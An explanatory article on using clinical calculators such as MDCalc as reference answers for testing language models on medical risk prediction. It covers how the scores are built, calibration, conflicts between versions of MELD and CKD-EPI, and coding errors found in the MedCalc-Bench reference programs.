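# Using clinical calculators such as MDCalc as ground truth for evaluating language models on medical risk prediction

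## What clinical calculators compute, and three meanings of a right answer

A clinical calculator is a published rule that turns stated facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a laboratory result, into a score, an estimate or a probability. Doctors use these rules to estimate the stroke risk of a patient with an irregular heartbeat, judge how well the kidneys are filtering, or decide whether someone with chest pain can safely go home. Because the rule is fixed and public, its output can also serve as an answer key. To test whether a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that produces text in reply to text) can estimate medical risk, researchers describe a patient to it, ask for the quantity, and compare the reply with the calculator's number. The answer counted as right in such a test is called the reference answer, or label, and what it stands for is the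 ground truth.

Clinical calculators differ a good deal in what their numbers represent, so matching one calculator may show more about a model's fitness for medical work than matching another.

### MDCalc and the people who use it

Most tests of this kind draw their calculators from MDCalc, a website launched in 2005 by two emergency physicians, Graham Walker and Joseph Habboushe. They still owned and ran it in about 2019, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions* page from that time. Academic researchers publish a score or formula, and MDCalc turns it into an input form with accompanying text on when to use it, where it goes wrong and what to do next. Practicing academic physicians write that text for a small honorarium, and other physicians check it. MDCalc generally expects at least one published study confirming the score in patients other than those used to develop it. It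 also considers how useful a tool is at the bedside and how many users ask for it.

MDCalc's catalogue grew from 80 calculators in 2013 to more than 500 in 2019. MDCalc (2025) reported more than 800 when it announced that it would start rating each tool on its importance, its ease of use and its scientific soundness, which covers how the developers built the model, how well it performs, and bias. The company presumably would not rate its calculators if it considered them all equally good, so answer keys taken from the site will also vary in quality.

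MDCalc estimates that about 65 percent of American physicians used it every week at the start of 2018, and more recently that over 80 percent of American clinicians use it. These figures are approximate because users don't have to register. *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the most widely used test of language models on medical calculations, describes MDCalc as the calculator site that clinicians use most.

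Two cases from MDCalc's blog illustrate how clinicians use its calculators. In the first, taken from a reader's email, a critical care physician in Australia had two very sick patients and one intensive-care bed. She calculated a PESI score, which grades the severity of a clot in the lungs, for the more stable patient, judged that he could safely go to an ordinary ward, and gave the bed to the other, a woman with sepsis. In the second, a teenager arrives strapped to a backboard after a minor car crash. She meets all five low-risk criteria of the NEXUS rule, so she doesn't need a neck scan. MDCalc chose both stories, and they don't show how often such decisions turn out well. They do show that a wrong result matters, because clinicians can act on it within minutes.

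MDCalc also warns that language models can make serious mistakes on tasks clinicians assume are simple, "such as running a risk score". The warning accompanies a partnership on cross-checking clinical AI, so the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but claims like this are easy to test with a calculator.

### Points, equations and probabilities

A point score adds points for each criterion the patient meets. In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, older age adds one or two points, certain changes on the electrocardiogram add two, and the total is a small whole number. Khandekar and colleagues call these calculators "rule-based".

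An equation calculator puts the patient's values into a formula and returns a number or a date. Bazett's formula, for example, corrects the QT interval for heart rate. The QT interval, read off an electrocardiogram, is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. The formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, so a measured interval of 400 milliseconds becomes 400 / √0.8, or about 447 milliseconds. Other equation calculators estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, or a due date from the last menstrual period.

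Of the 55 popular MDCalc tools that Khandekar and colleagues selected, 19 are point scores and 36 are equation calculators. The equations need one to seven facts about the patient, and the point scores need three to 31. A mistake in reading the patient's details affects the two kinds differently. Misreading the QT interval as 410 moves the corrected value to 458, an error of about two percent. Missing one criterion in a point score changes the total by a whole point or two, which can move the patient into another risk category (such as low, intermediate or high risk).

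A risk model returns the probability that something will happen, such as a 4 percent chance of death within 90 days of an operation. One example is the VOCAL-Penn score, which according to MDCalc gives four separate risk predictions for patients with cirrhosis who face surgery. A risk model is usually an equation, but because it predicts the future, later events can show that it was wrong even when the arithmetic was right. If it gives each of a thousand patients a 4 percent risk of death and 120 of them die, it underestimated the risk for that group. Later events can't reveal an arithmetic error in a corrected QT interval, which describes the patient now.

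Many point scores produce a count, but clinicians want the risk that goes with it. They read that risk from a table showing how often patients with each total had the event in an earlier study. The table is separate evidence from the scoring rule. Khandekar and colleagues classify all twelve of their risk calculators as point scores. A language model can match a point total without stating a probability.

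### How a risk calculator is made

The textbook route begins with a cohort, a group of patients whose characteristics the researchers record at the start and whom they then follow to see who has the event. The researchers choose predictors they expect to matter and that a clinician can easily obtain. Then they fit a weight to each one, commonly by logistic regression, which models the probability p of the event as

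ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a predictor (1 if the patient has diabetes, 0 if not), each b is its weight, and fitting finds the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for hypertension, 0.5 for diabetes and 0.9 for an earlier stroke (these numbers are invented). So that doctors can add up the score in their heads, the developers divide the weights by a common unit and round, which gives one point for hypertension, one for diabetes and two for an earlier stroke. Rounding loses information, since hypertension and diabetes now count the same even though diabetes raised the odds of the event slightly more in the fitted model.

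The last step is to validate the score in other patients. Weights fitted to one group reflect some chance patterns in that group as well as real ones, so a score nearly always performs better in the cohort used to develop it than anywhere else.

Real scores do not always follow this route. The widely used CHA2DS2-VASc estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm). Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010), in *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, took an existing British scheme and added risk factors that earlier studies had pointed to. Rather than fitting the points by regression, they gave two points to each "definitive" factor (an earlier stroke or clot, age 75 or over) and one to each "combination" factor. They then tested the scheme in 1,084 patients from a survey of cardiology practices in 35 European countries. When they ran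 a regression on those patients, female sex was the only factor with a statistically significant effect of its own, so even an earlier stroke, worth two points, did not reach significance.

This is less damning than it sounds, because the published percentages imply only about 25 events in the whole cohort, far too few to determine eight weights. The missing patients are a bigger worry. Chan (2024), in *CHA₂DS₂-VASc Score for Atrial Fibrillation Stroke Risk*, a review for MDCalc's own journal, points out that 31 percent of eligible patients were left out of the analysis because nobody knew whether they had had an event. Lip and colleagues found that patients who were known to be alive or dead, but not known to have had or avoided a clot or stroke, had died far more often than those with complete records (24 percent against 4 percent). Some of those deaths may well have been from strokes.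 Researchers have tested the score in many later cohorts, and its standing rests more on those results than on the original study.

### Discrimination and calibration

Validation studies put two different questions to a risk estimate, and an estimate can do well on one and badly on the other.

Discrimination is how well the estimate ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the C-statistic, which is calculated from all possible pairs of one patient who had the event and one who did not. It is the share of pairs in which the patient who had the event had the higher estimate, with ties counting half. For example, if two patients with predicted risks of 30 and 10 percent have strokes, and three with predicted risks of 20, 5 and 5 percent do not, there are six pairs. The patient at 30 percent outranks all three patients without strokes, and the patient at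 10 percent outranks two of them, so the C-statistic is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of events. If a calculator assigns a 10 percent risk to each of 200 patients and 20 of them have the event, it is well calibrated for that group. If only 8 do, it overstates their risk by a factor of 2.5.

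Halving every prediction for the five patients above gives 15, 5, 10, 2.5 and 2.5 percent. The order is unchanged, so the C-statistic is still 0.83, but any agreement with real frequencies is lost. A bare point total can therefore discriminate between patients, but a score of 4 is not a probability, so its calibration can't be assessed until someone attaches a rate to it.

### One score, several stroke rates

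In atrial fibrillation, blood can pool in the heart and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes an ischemic stroke. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding, so the doctor needs to estimate the patient's stroke risk without them. The CHA2DS2-VASc score, which ranges from 0 to 9, adds points for the risk factors abbreviated in its name: congestive heart failure (1 point), hypertension (1), age 75 or over (2), diabetes (1), earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot (2), vascular disease (1), age 65 to 74 (1) and female sex (1).

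A 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes, and none of the other conditions, gets one point each for her age, hypertension, diabetes and sex, so her score is 4. Anyone who applies the rule to those facts gets the same score, in any country and any year.

Even this depends on using the right rule and an accurate copy of it. The scoring table in Chan's review lists the top age band as ">75" instead of the original's 75 and over, so a literal reader would give a patient of exactly 75 no points for age. The European Society of Cardiology, in its 2024 guidelines, favors a version without the sex criterion, CHA2DS2-VA, on which the same woman scores 3. Both problems can be settled by naming the rule and checking its source.

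Her yearly risk of stroke has to be estimated from groups of patients followed over time. *Ischemic stroke risk estimation in patients without oral anticoagulation* (Wicke, Schaller and colleagues, 2019) used German insurance records to follow 30,229 untreated patients and compared the results with those of earlier cohorts. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* (Teppo, Lip and colleagues, 2024) similarly counted strokes among 144,879 people in Finland with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The table gives the rates for patients with a score of 4. The Finnish rows come from Teppo and colleagues, and the rest come from the German comparison. A hundred person-years is equivalent to following a hundred patients for a year.

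| Patients with a score of 4 | Event counted | Events per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original European survey, 2003–2004 | any thromboembolic event | 1.9 |
| Germany, insurance records, 2015–2016 | ischemic stroke | 2.3 |
| Germany, same patients | any thromboembolic event | 3.6 |
| Great Britain | ischemic stroke | 4.0 |
| Sweden, hospital registry | ischemic stroke | 4.8 |
| Sweden, same patients | any thromboembolic event | 6.7 |
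| Finland, new diagnoses, 2007–2008 | ischemic stroke | 6.8 |
| Finland, new diagnoses, 2017–2018 | ischemic stroke | 6.4 |

The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different events. Thromboembolic events can include clots in the lung or a limb, so those rows should be higher than the stroke rows. But the stroke rows alone range from 2.3 to 6.8, and chance does not explain that range. The German figure is based on 215 strokes and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.6, while the interval for the later Finnish figure is 5.3 to 7.6.

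The more likely explanation is that the cohorts contain different people. The Finnish researchers followed patients for the first year after diagnosis. The German researchers included anyone with a recorded diagnosis, even people who had lived with the condition for years, and the Swedish data came from hospital discharges, which probably means sicker patients. All of these studies also follow people who went untreated because they or their doctor decided against treatment, and the reasons for that decision may be linked to higher or lower risk. In Finland, 20 percent of patients were dropped from the count in 2007–2008 because they started an anticoagulant. By 2017–2018 that figure was 68 percent, so the patients who remained were a much more unusual group. Wicke and colleagues also suggest that hospitals in different countries may record the same episode under different diagnoses.

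The choice of score also changes the estimated risk, even within one cohort. In the 2017–2018 Finnish data, the woman's group had 6.4 strokes per 100 person-years if the score counts her sex and 5.1 if it does not, because the two scores group her with different patients.

The disagreement would change what a doctor tells this patient more than what the doctor prescribes, since the guidelines that Wicke and colleagues cite recommend anticoagulants for women with a score of 3 or more. At lower scores, it affects the decision to prescribe. Teppo and colleagues, following recent American guidelines, use 1 and 2 percent a year as the cutoffs between low, moderate and high risk. A systematic review cited in *Net clinical benefit of warfarin in individuals with atrial fibrillation* found yearly stroke rates between 0.1 and 6.6 percent for patients with a score of 1, depending on the study, so a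 patient with that score could fall in any of the three categories.

### Three things a reference answer can stand for

When a test marks "4" as the right answer for the woman, it might be claiming any of three things.

An answer of 4 might mean only that the rule returns 4 for the inputs "72, female, hypertension, diabetes". Whether that is true depends on arithmetic and a published table, not on whether the woman exists.

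It might mean that 4 is the answer a careful physician would reach after reading her notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) takes this view. It defines ground truth as the answer "a conscientious physician would provide" and treats the reference answer stored in a dataset as only an estimate of it, which can be wrong. Notes rarely list a calculator's inputs neatly. Hers might record a blood pressure of 160/100 without using the word hypertension, leaving the reader to recognize it. They might mention an old weakness of the left arm that a careful reader would attribute to a past stroke, which would make her score 6. Or they might leave out her medical history, in which case the best answer is that the score can't be computed from this note. Software that receives "no earlier stroke" as an input will return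 4 in all these cases, which is correct for the input it was given. Ye and colleagues therefore check separately for errors in finding the facts and in applying the rule. They also count cases where someone has asked for a score that does not suit the patient. Physicians are not a perfect standard, since two careful ones can disagree about whether a borderline blood pressure counts as hypertension.

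The claim might also concern what happens to her. She will either have a stroke in the coming year or not, so a score of 4 is the wrong kind of answer, and neither result would show that 4, 2.3 percent or 6.4 percent was mistaken. We can only check risk estimates against outcomes across many patients. Among a hundred untreated patients like her, about two would have a stroke within a year at the German rate and about six at the later Finnish rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among a thousand, the figures are 23 and 64, and the difference would be hard to miss.

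Most tests built on calculators adopt the first meaning, at least in how they produce their answers, because it makes reference answers easy to produce and grade. Once someone has written the rule as a short program, producing a thousand answers takes hardly more work than producing ten. Checking by hand is slower, and the physicians who worked with Ye and colleagues recomputed 50 cases from a dataset of 11,100. Outcomes are even harder to collect. The German study needed two years of records on 30,229 patients to observe 961 strokes, and nearly a third of the patients in the original European study were lost to follow-up within a year. A calculator's answer is also exact, so graders don't have to debate whether a reply is close enough, and it stays the same when newer models are tested later.

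A reader can also check the score step by step. Khandekar and colleagues divide the task into knowing the rule, finding the relevant facts in the note and doing the sum, and a wrong answer can often be traced to one of these. If a model shows its working and scores the woman at 3, a reader can go through the criteria and see that it omitted, say, the point for female sex. A reader can't check an answer of "about 5 percent a year" in the same way. That figure is close to the Swedish rate and more than double the German one, and the rule doesn't specify which of them she should be compared with.

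## Choosing the calculator and coding its rule correctly

Building a test of this kind requires choosing a calculator and writing its rule as a program, called the reference implementation, which computes a reference answer from each patient's values. If the program is wrong, a model loses marks for applying the rule correctly and gains them for making the same mistake. The accuracy figure still looks ordinary, so mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later.

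### What makes a calculator usable

The easiest calculators to defend have a published formula and inputs that two readers of the same chart would agree on. The CKD-EPI creatinine equation is a good example. It uses the patient's age, sex and blood creatinine to estimate how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a page from the US government's institute for kidney disease (NIDDK), gives the full formula with its units and ranges.

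The Wells criteria for pulmonary embolism, a score for suspected clots in the lungs, are harder to use because one criterion is the doctor's opinion on whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis, or at least as likely as any other. For one sample case, Khandekar and colleagues set that item to "true" on a form and had a clinician write a patient note to match. A model that rates another diagnosis as more likely after reading the note would lose points even though it applied the criteria correctly. The builder can avoid this by stating the doctor's opinion in the note or by choosing another score.

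Researchers also need to know the exact cut-offs, including whether a value equal to a cut-off counts as above or below it. They need to know the version too, because medical societies revise these rules.

Finally, a test of risk prediction should use calculators that output a risk. In Khandekar and colleagues' MedCalc-Bench dataset, only 12 of the 55 calculators are labelled "risk". They supply 240 of the 1,047 cases, so more than three-quarters of a model's overall score comes from other calculations, such as body mass index or a due date.

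The risk category includes the Wells criteria, which concern a clot the patient either has or doesn't have today, and the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. The Framingham score, which gives a ten-year probability of a heart attack or death from coronary disease, is instead listed under "lab test", as is MELD-Na, which predicts death from liver disease. Framingham and MELD-Na together have only 21 cases. A model's result in the risk category therefore only roughly measures how well it predicts events, and a builder who wants to measure that has to check what each calculator predicts.

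### One patient under two versions of MELD

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the dataset's code and ran models on its questions. He names conflicts between versions as one of the three main ways that models working from memory went wrong, since a model may recall a valid formula that isn't the one in the answer key.

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, shows how far apart two valid answers can be. Transplant services use it to rank people waiting for a liver by how likely they are to die soon. *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation*, a 2026 study that calculated three versions for the same patients, gives the original as

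MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine and bilirubin are in milligrams per deciliter, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Any of the three values below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4 counts as 4. The second version, MELD-Na, adds a correction for low blood sodium (Na), with sodium held between 125 and 137:

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32(137 − Na) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − Na)

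The third version, MELD 3.0, changes the weights, adds sex and albumin (a protein the liver makes), and counts creatinine above 3 as 3:

MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 1.85(3.5 − albumin) + 0.82(137 − Na) + [4.56 − 0.24(137 − Na)] × ln(bilirubin) + [11.14 − 1.83(3.5 − albumin)] × ln(creatinine)

A hypothetical woman has a creatinine of 1.0, a bilirubin of 2.0, an INR of 1.2, an albumin of 2.5 and a normal sodium of 137. Her creatinine adds nothing to the score because the logarithm of 1 is zero, and her sodium also adds nothing.

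| Contribution | Original MELD | MELD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 2.62 | 3.16 |
| INR | 2.04 | 1.66 |
| Albumin | not used | 1.85 |
| Female sex | not used | 1.33 |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.00 |
| Total | 11.09 | 14.00 |
| Score | 11 | 14 |

MELD-Na also gives 11, since her sodium is normal. If her sodium were 125, MELD 3.0 would give 22, and MELD-Na would give 11 or 23, depending on whether the sodium correction applies. The formula above leaves out the rule for this. According to the calculator page of BackTable, a medical education site, the program first rounds the original MELD to a whole number and applies the correction only if the result is more than 11. Hers rounds to 11, so she gets no correction. A programmer who compares the unrounded 11.09 with 11, or who follows the formula as the 2026 study prints it, will apply the correction and get 23. The same page lists three-month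 mortality as 6.0 percent for scores of 10 to 19 and 19.6 percent for scores of 20 to 29, so applying the correction more than triples her stated risk.

Converting the score into a probability requires another choice. Merck Manuals' *MELD 3.0 Score Including Serum Albumin* estimates 90-day survival as 0.946 raised to the power e^(0.17698 × score − 3.56). A score of 14 gives 98.1 percent survival, or a 1.9 percent risk of death, while the older table gives a 6.0 percent risk for a score of 11. A question about this woman's risk of dying within three months therefore has to specify both the score and the conversion.

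The right version depends on the date and the country. The American transplant network, OPTN, planned to switch to MELD 3.0 on July 13, 2023. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* explains that creatinine tends to be lower in people with less muscle, so the older score made many women's kidneys look healthier than they were and understated these women's risk of dying on the waiting list. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, was still using the original formula in 2024, according to *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections*. ReMELD, a revision proposed for Eurotransplant, would give the woman with normal sodium a score of 13.

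MELD 3.0 ranks patients by their risk of death within three months only slightly better than the older MELD-Na, so using MELD-Na doesn't show poor medical judgment. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0*, a 2026 review, reports C-statistics of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 and 0.862 for MELD-Na. A test whose answer key uses MELD 3.0 may still mark a model wrong for answering with MELD-Na.

### Kidney function and stroke risk

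CKD-EPI has the same problem. The 2009 equation multiplies the result by 1.159 if the patient is Black, as QxMD's *eGFR using CKD-EPI (2021 update)* records. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended a replacement without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

Here eGFR is the estimated filtration rate and Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter. The break point κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. As creatinine rises, the estimate falls more steeply above κ than below it, where α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women.

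Tufts Medicine's *Implementation of the 2021 CKD-EPI GFR equations* (2021), a guide for hospital laboratories, compares the 2009 and 2021 equations for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5. The 2009 equation gives 62 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't, while the 2021 equation gives 56 in both cases. An estimate below 60 is one of the usual signs of chronic kidney disease, so switching equations can move a Black man across that threshold. The 2009 equation also uses the patient's race, which many patient notes leave out.

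Here too, the newer version isn't more accurate for everyone. NIDDK says that the 2021 equation overestimates kidney function by about 4 percent on average in people who aren't Black and underestimates it by about 4 percent in people who are. The task force supported the change because it thought race should not be in the formula.

CHA2DS2-VASc and the newer CHA2DS2-VA are stroke risk scores that differ only in the point that CHA2DS2-VASc adds for female sex. If a model used CHA2DS2-VA and the answer key used CHA2DS2-VASc, the model would get every man's score right and every woman's score exactly one point too low. Someone reading the results by sex might well mistake this mismatch for bias against women.

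A benchmark builder can easily avoid these problems by stating the calculator version in the question and storing it with the reference answer. Whether a model knows which version applies in a given country and year is also worth testing, but this needs separate questions that state both.

### What an audit of the code found

Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 of the MedCalc-Bench programs with the original publications, MDCalc's pages or clinical guidelines, wrote tests for each, and used language models to help review the code. He reports more than 20 errors in four classes, and his table itemizes 20 of them:

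- nine in logic or formulas
- five that are runtime or implementation bugs
- three at thresholds
- three in precision or rounding

The wrong constant for men in CKD-EPI is probably the easiest error to understand. The code used 0.7, the value for women, instead of the 0.9 that both NIDDK and Tufts Medicine give. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0, the correct estimate is 92, but the code returns 68, close to the 69 for a woman of the same age and creatinine. Every man with a creatinine above 0.9 would get an estimate 26 percent too low.

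Two other faults removed points without any warning. In the Charlson index, which adds up a patient's long-term illnesses, the program looked for an entry spelled "liver_diease". The patient data had the correct spelling, so no patient got points for liver disease. In APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care, the code stored severe organ failure or a weakened immune system under one name and looked it up under another, so no patient got the points for chronic ill health. Krohn-Grimberghe traced ten disputed answers to the APACHE II fault.

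Such errors go unnoticed because of how the programs treat missing information. Khandekar and colleagues include the full code for the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which grades bleeding in the gut, in an appendix. If a finding such as fainting or liver disease isn't in the data, the program assumes the patient doesn't have it, so a finding whose name is misspelled is scored as absent. Krohn-Grimberghe also found broken file paths in the code for another kidney equation and for CURB-65. These are less dangerous, since a program that can't find a file usually stops and somebody notices.

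Not all of the 20 are bugs. Krohn-Grimberghe counts the code's use of MELD-Na as an error, and he updated it to MELD 3.0. The dataset calls this calculator "MELD Na (UNOS/OPTN)", which names both a formula and the American organizations that used it, but those organizations switched to MELD 3.0 in 2023. Putting the new formula under the old name would make the reference answer wrong for anyone who took the question literally. It would be better to keep MELD-Na, state that the calculator uses it, and add MELD 3.0 as a separate calculator. He also changed the factor for converting fentanyl patches to an equivalent dose of morphine from 0.13 to 2.4, citing American guidance from 2022. Here the original factor was probably wrong rather than outdated, because a revision of the guidance is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold difference.

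The audit counts faults in the code, not wrong reference answers, and the two counts can differ a lot. A misprinted formula in an explanation may change no answers, while the wrong constant in CKD-EPI could change the answers for most of the men.

### CURB-65 and the patient at 20

One correction in the audit appears to make the code worse. CURB-65 estimates the risk of death from pneumonia, giving one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. The original code gave the urea point when blood urea nitrogen was above 19 milligrams per deciliter. Krohn-Grimberghe changed the threshold to above 20.

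Lim and colleagues, who introduced the score in 2003, set the cut-off at a urea above 7 millimoles per liter. American laboratories report the weight of the nitrogen in the urea instead. A millimole of urea contains about 28 milligrams of nitrogen, so 7 millimoles per liter is 196 milligrams per liter, or 19.6 milligrams per deciliter. A patient with a value of 20 is above the original cut-off and should get the point.

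| Urea nitrogen (mg/dL) | Urea (mmol/L) | Original rule: urea above 7 | Code: above 19 | Code: above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19.3 | 6.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 20.0 | 7.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 21.0 | 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For results in whole numbers, "above 19" matches the original rule at every value, while "above 20" is wrong for every patient at exactly 20. If the laboratory reports decimals, "above 19" is also wrong for patients between 19 and 19.6. A program that converts the result to mmol/L and compares it with 7 avoids both errors.

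Krohn-Grimberghe's higher figure also appears in *Correlation of Pneumonia Severity Index and CURB-65 Score with Neutrophil/Lymphocyte Ratio*, a 2025 study that gives the criterion as more than 7 millimoles per liter or more than 20 milligrams per deciliter. A patient at exactly 20 milligrams per deciliter meets the first condition but not the second. Guideline Central's *CURB-65 Severity Score*, an online calculator that cites Lim and colleagues, uses 19 milligrams per deciliter.

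The two also differ on other criteria. The 2025 study gives points for a respiratory rate above 30, a diastolic pressure below 60 and an age above 65. Guideline Central's page also gives the point at exactly 30, 60 or 65. Consider a 65-year-old who isn't confused, breathes 30 times a minute, and has a blood pressure of 100/60 and a urea nitrogen of 20. Guideline Central's rule gives this patient 4 points, while the study's list, read literally and in American units, gives none. The study treats any score above 2 as high risk, so the choice of rule changes this patient's risk category. The list may only be loosely worded, but a programmer working from it would copy the wording.

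Researchers also adapt scores on purpose. *New models to predict survival of patients with difficult ventilator-weaning* (2026) kept the cut-off of 19 but replaced the breathing criterion with the type of ventilator, because a ventilator largely sets the patient's breathing rate. This change is sensible for those patients but would be wrong in an answer key labeled simply "CURB-65". A recent paper that uses a score is therefore a worse source for the scoring rule than the paper that defined it.

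### Tests for a reference implementation

The first check on a coded rule is to run any published examples. Tufts Medicine provides 16 test patients for CKD-EPI, men and women aged 27 and 54, with creatinine values just below, at, just above and further above the break points. A 27-year-old man with a creatinine of 0.90 should have an eGFR of 120. With the wrong constant for men, the result is 89, so this one case would have exposed the error. Few calculators come with such a table, so for the rest, someone has to work several cases by hand from the original paper.

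Every cut-off then needs three test patients, with values just below it, exactly on it and just above it. The printed Glasgow-Blatchford code gives four points for a urea nitrogen from 28 up to but not including 70, and six points above 70. A patient at exactly 70 gets none because no line of the code covers that value, and testing only 69 and 71 would miss the error. (Krohn-Grimberghe describes the fault as a score of four that should be six, so the code may have changed after publication.) The code has similar gaps for hemoglobin at exactly 12 for men and exactly 10 for women. Raising one input step by step and checking that the score never moves in the wrong direction would find all three gaps.

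For a woman with hemoglobin below 10, the same code adds six points to the total but lists three in its written explanation, so checking only the total would miss the error. MedCalc-Bench includes these explanations in its reference answers, so tests need to cover them too.

The simplest way to check unit conversion is to enter the same blood result in both units and see whether the answers agree. Krohn-Grimberghe found that the Child-Pugh program, which grades cirrhosis, used 548.66 instead of 584.66 for bilirubin's molecular weight. A bilirubin of 36 micromoles per liter is 2.1 milligrams per deciliter and should score two points, but with the wrong weight it converts to just under 2.0 and scores one.

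Rounding can cause similar errors. Tufts Medicine advises laboratories to report creatinine to two decimal places. In a man, rounding 1.04 down to 1.0 before the calculation raises the estimated GFR by almost 5 percent.

Some rules apply to so few patients that a dataset of real patients may not include any of them. For MELD, a patient who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week is assigned a creatinine of 4.0, whatever the laboratory measured. If the measured value is 2.0, this adds 6.6 points. *A four-parameter laboratory risk stratification model at admission for 90-day mortality* (2026) included this rule when it calculated MELD for 77 patients, but the rule applied to none of them. In MELD 3.0, OPTN gives the 1.33 points for female sex to adolescents of both sexes, and those who joined the waiting list before turning 18 keep the points afterward. Two 19-year-old men with identical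 blood results can therefore have different scores. To test such rules, the benchmark's builder has to invent patients they apply to, or else state that the benchmark doesn't cover them.

Developers should decide how to handle missing inputs before they write tests. When OPTN introduced MELD 3.0, it announced that a candidate without a required laboratory value would have no calculated score and would drop to a priority of 6, the lowest on the scale. This rule penalizes the patient, but it avoids treating the missing value as normal. A reference implementation can similarly distinguish "absent" from "not recorded" and return no score when a necessary value is missing. It should also reject any input name it doesn't recognize, which would have caught the misspelled input name for liver disease on the first run.

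The last check is to run a second implementation on a few thousand made-up patients and look at every disagreement. For CKD-EPI, the builder can use Bikbov's R function *egfr.ckdepi.cr.2021*, which accepts creatinine in three units and by default treats 100 as the maximum suitable age. A disagreement about a 102-year-old would show the builder that their own program has no upper age limit. The lower limit can come from Tufts Medicine, which advises using a different equation for anyone under 18.

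Agreement between two implementations is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because programmers copy from the same websites. An R function for CURB-65, *curb65_pneumonia_severity*, gives the urea point above 19 milligrams per deciliter or above 7 millimoles per liter, depending on the units entered. For a patient at 19.3 milligrams per deciliter, both this function and the original MedCalc-Bench code would give the point, and both would be wrong by the original definition of CURB-65.

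## Writing the patients and producing the reference answers

Once the calculator program is correct, the benchmark builder needs patients to run it on. The builder can choose the inputs first and write a patient to match, or start from an existing note and work out the inputs. If the inputs are chosen first, the reference answer is almost certainly correct, but the model gets little text to read. An existing note gives the model realistic text, but someone has to decide what input values the note implies before the program can run.

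### One patient, written both ways

The 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes has a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 4. A builder who starts from those facts might write:

> A 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes. She has never had heart failure, vascular disease, a stroke, a mini-stroke or a clot.

The note names every criterion, so a model can reach 4 by matching words to the scoring table. A hospital doctor's note on the same woman might look more like this:

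> A 72-year-old woman came in with palpitations, and an electrocardiogram showed atrial fibrillation. Her blood pressure was 158/90 on arrival and 134/78 the next morning. She takes metformin and amlodipine.

Her age and sex give two points. People who take metformin usually have diabetes, but some take it for prediabetes. Amlodipine treats angina as well as high blood pressure. The note doesn't mention strokes.

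| Convention for reading the note | Score |
|---|---|
| Only named diagnoses count; anything unmentioned is absent | 2 |
| The same, but the blood pressure on arrival counts as hypertension | 3 |
| Drugs can establish a condition; anything unmentioned is absent | 4 |
| Anything unmentioned is unknown | no score |

Some guidelines recommend anticoagulants for women who score 3 or more, so the convention can affect whether the reference answer supports treatment. The model can't determine which row the builder chose unless it is given in the question.

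### Four sources of patients

| Source | Where the reference answer comes from | Main doubt about it | Closeness to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of a score's inputs | The program scores the chosen inputs | Errors in the rule or code | A list of findings, with little to interpret |
| Templated or clinician-written vignettes | The program scores preset inputs, or clinicians settle the answer | Whether the text matches the inputs | From one sentence to a short clinic note |
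| Published case reports | A person or model extracts the inputs, then the program scores them | Misread, repeated or missing findings | Real patients, but edited and often unusual |
| Hospital records | Clinicians read the record, or the builder uses its database fields | The same, plus documents that conflict | Closest to the real task |

For a score with few inputs, a test set can include every possible combination of inputs. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) did this for a score that estimates the probability of a clot in the lungs. The score's seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate bands give 2⁷ × 3 = 384 profiles. This tests the whole rule, but the mix of patients is very different from an emergency department's, since 217 of the profiles are high risk and only 11 are low risk. The method is also impractical for scores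 with many inputs, because 31 yes-or-no criteria would give more than two billion profiles.

Random sampling works for larger scores and for equations. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses it to cover 709 calculation tasks in Chinese, made up of 629 formulas and 80 scoring scales, compared with 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench. The generator picks a calculator, draws each input from a permitted range, adds the units and computes the answer. This breadth is useful for finding formulas a model hasn't learned.

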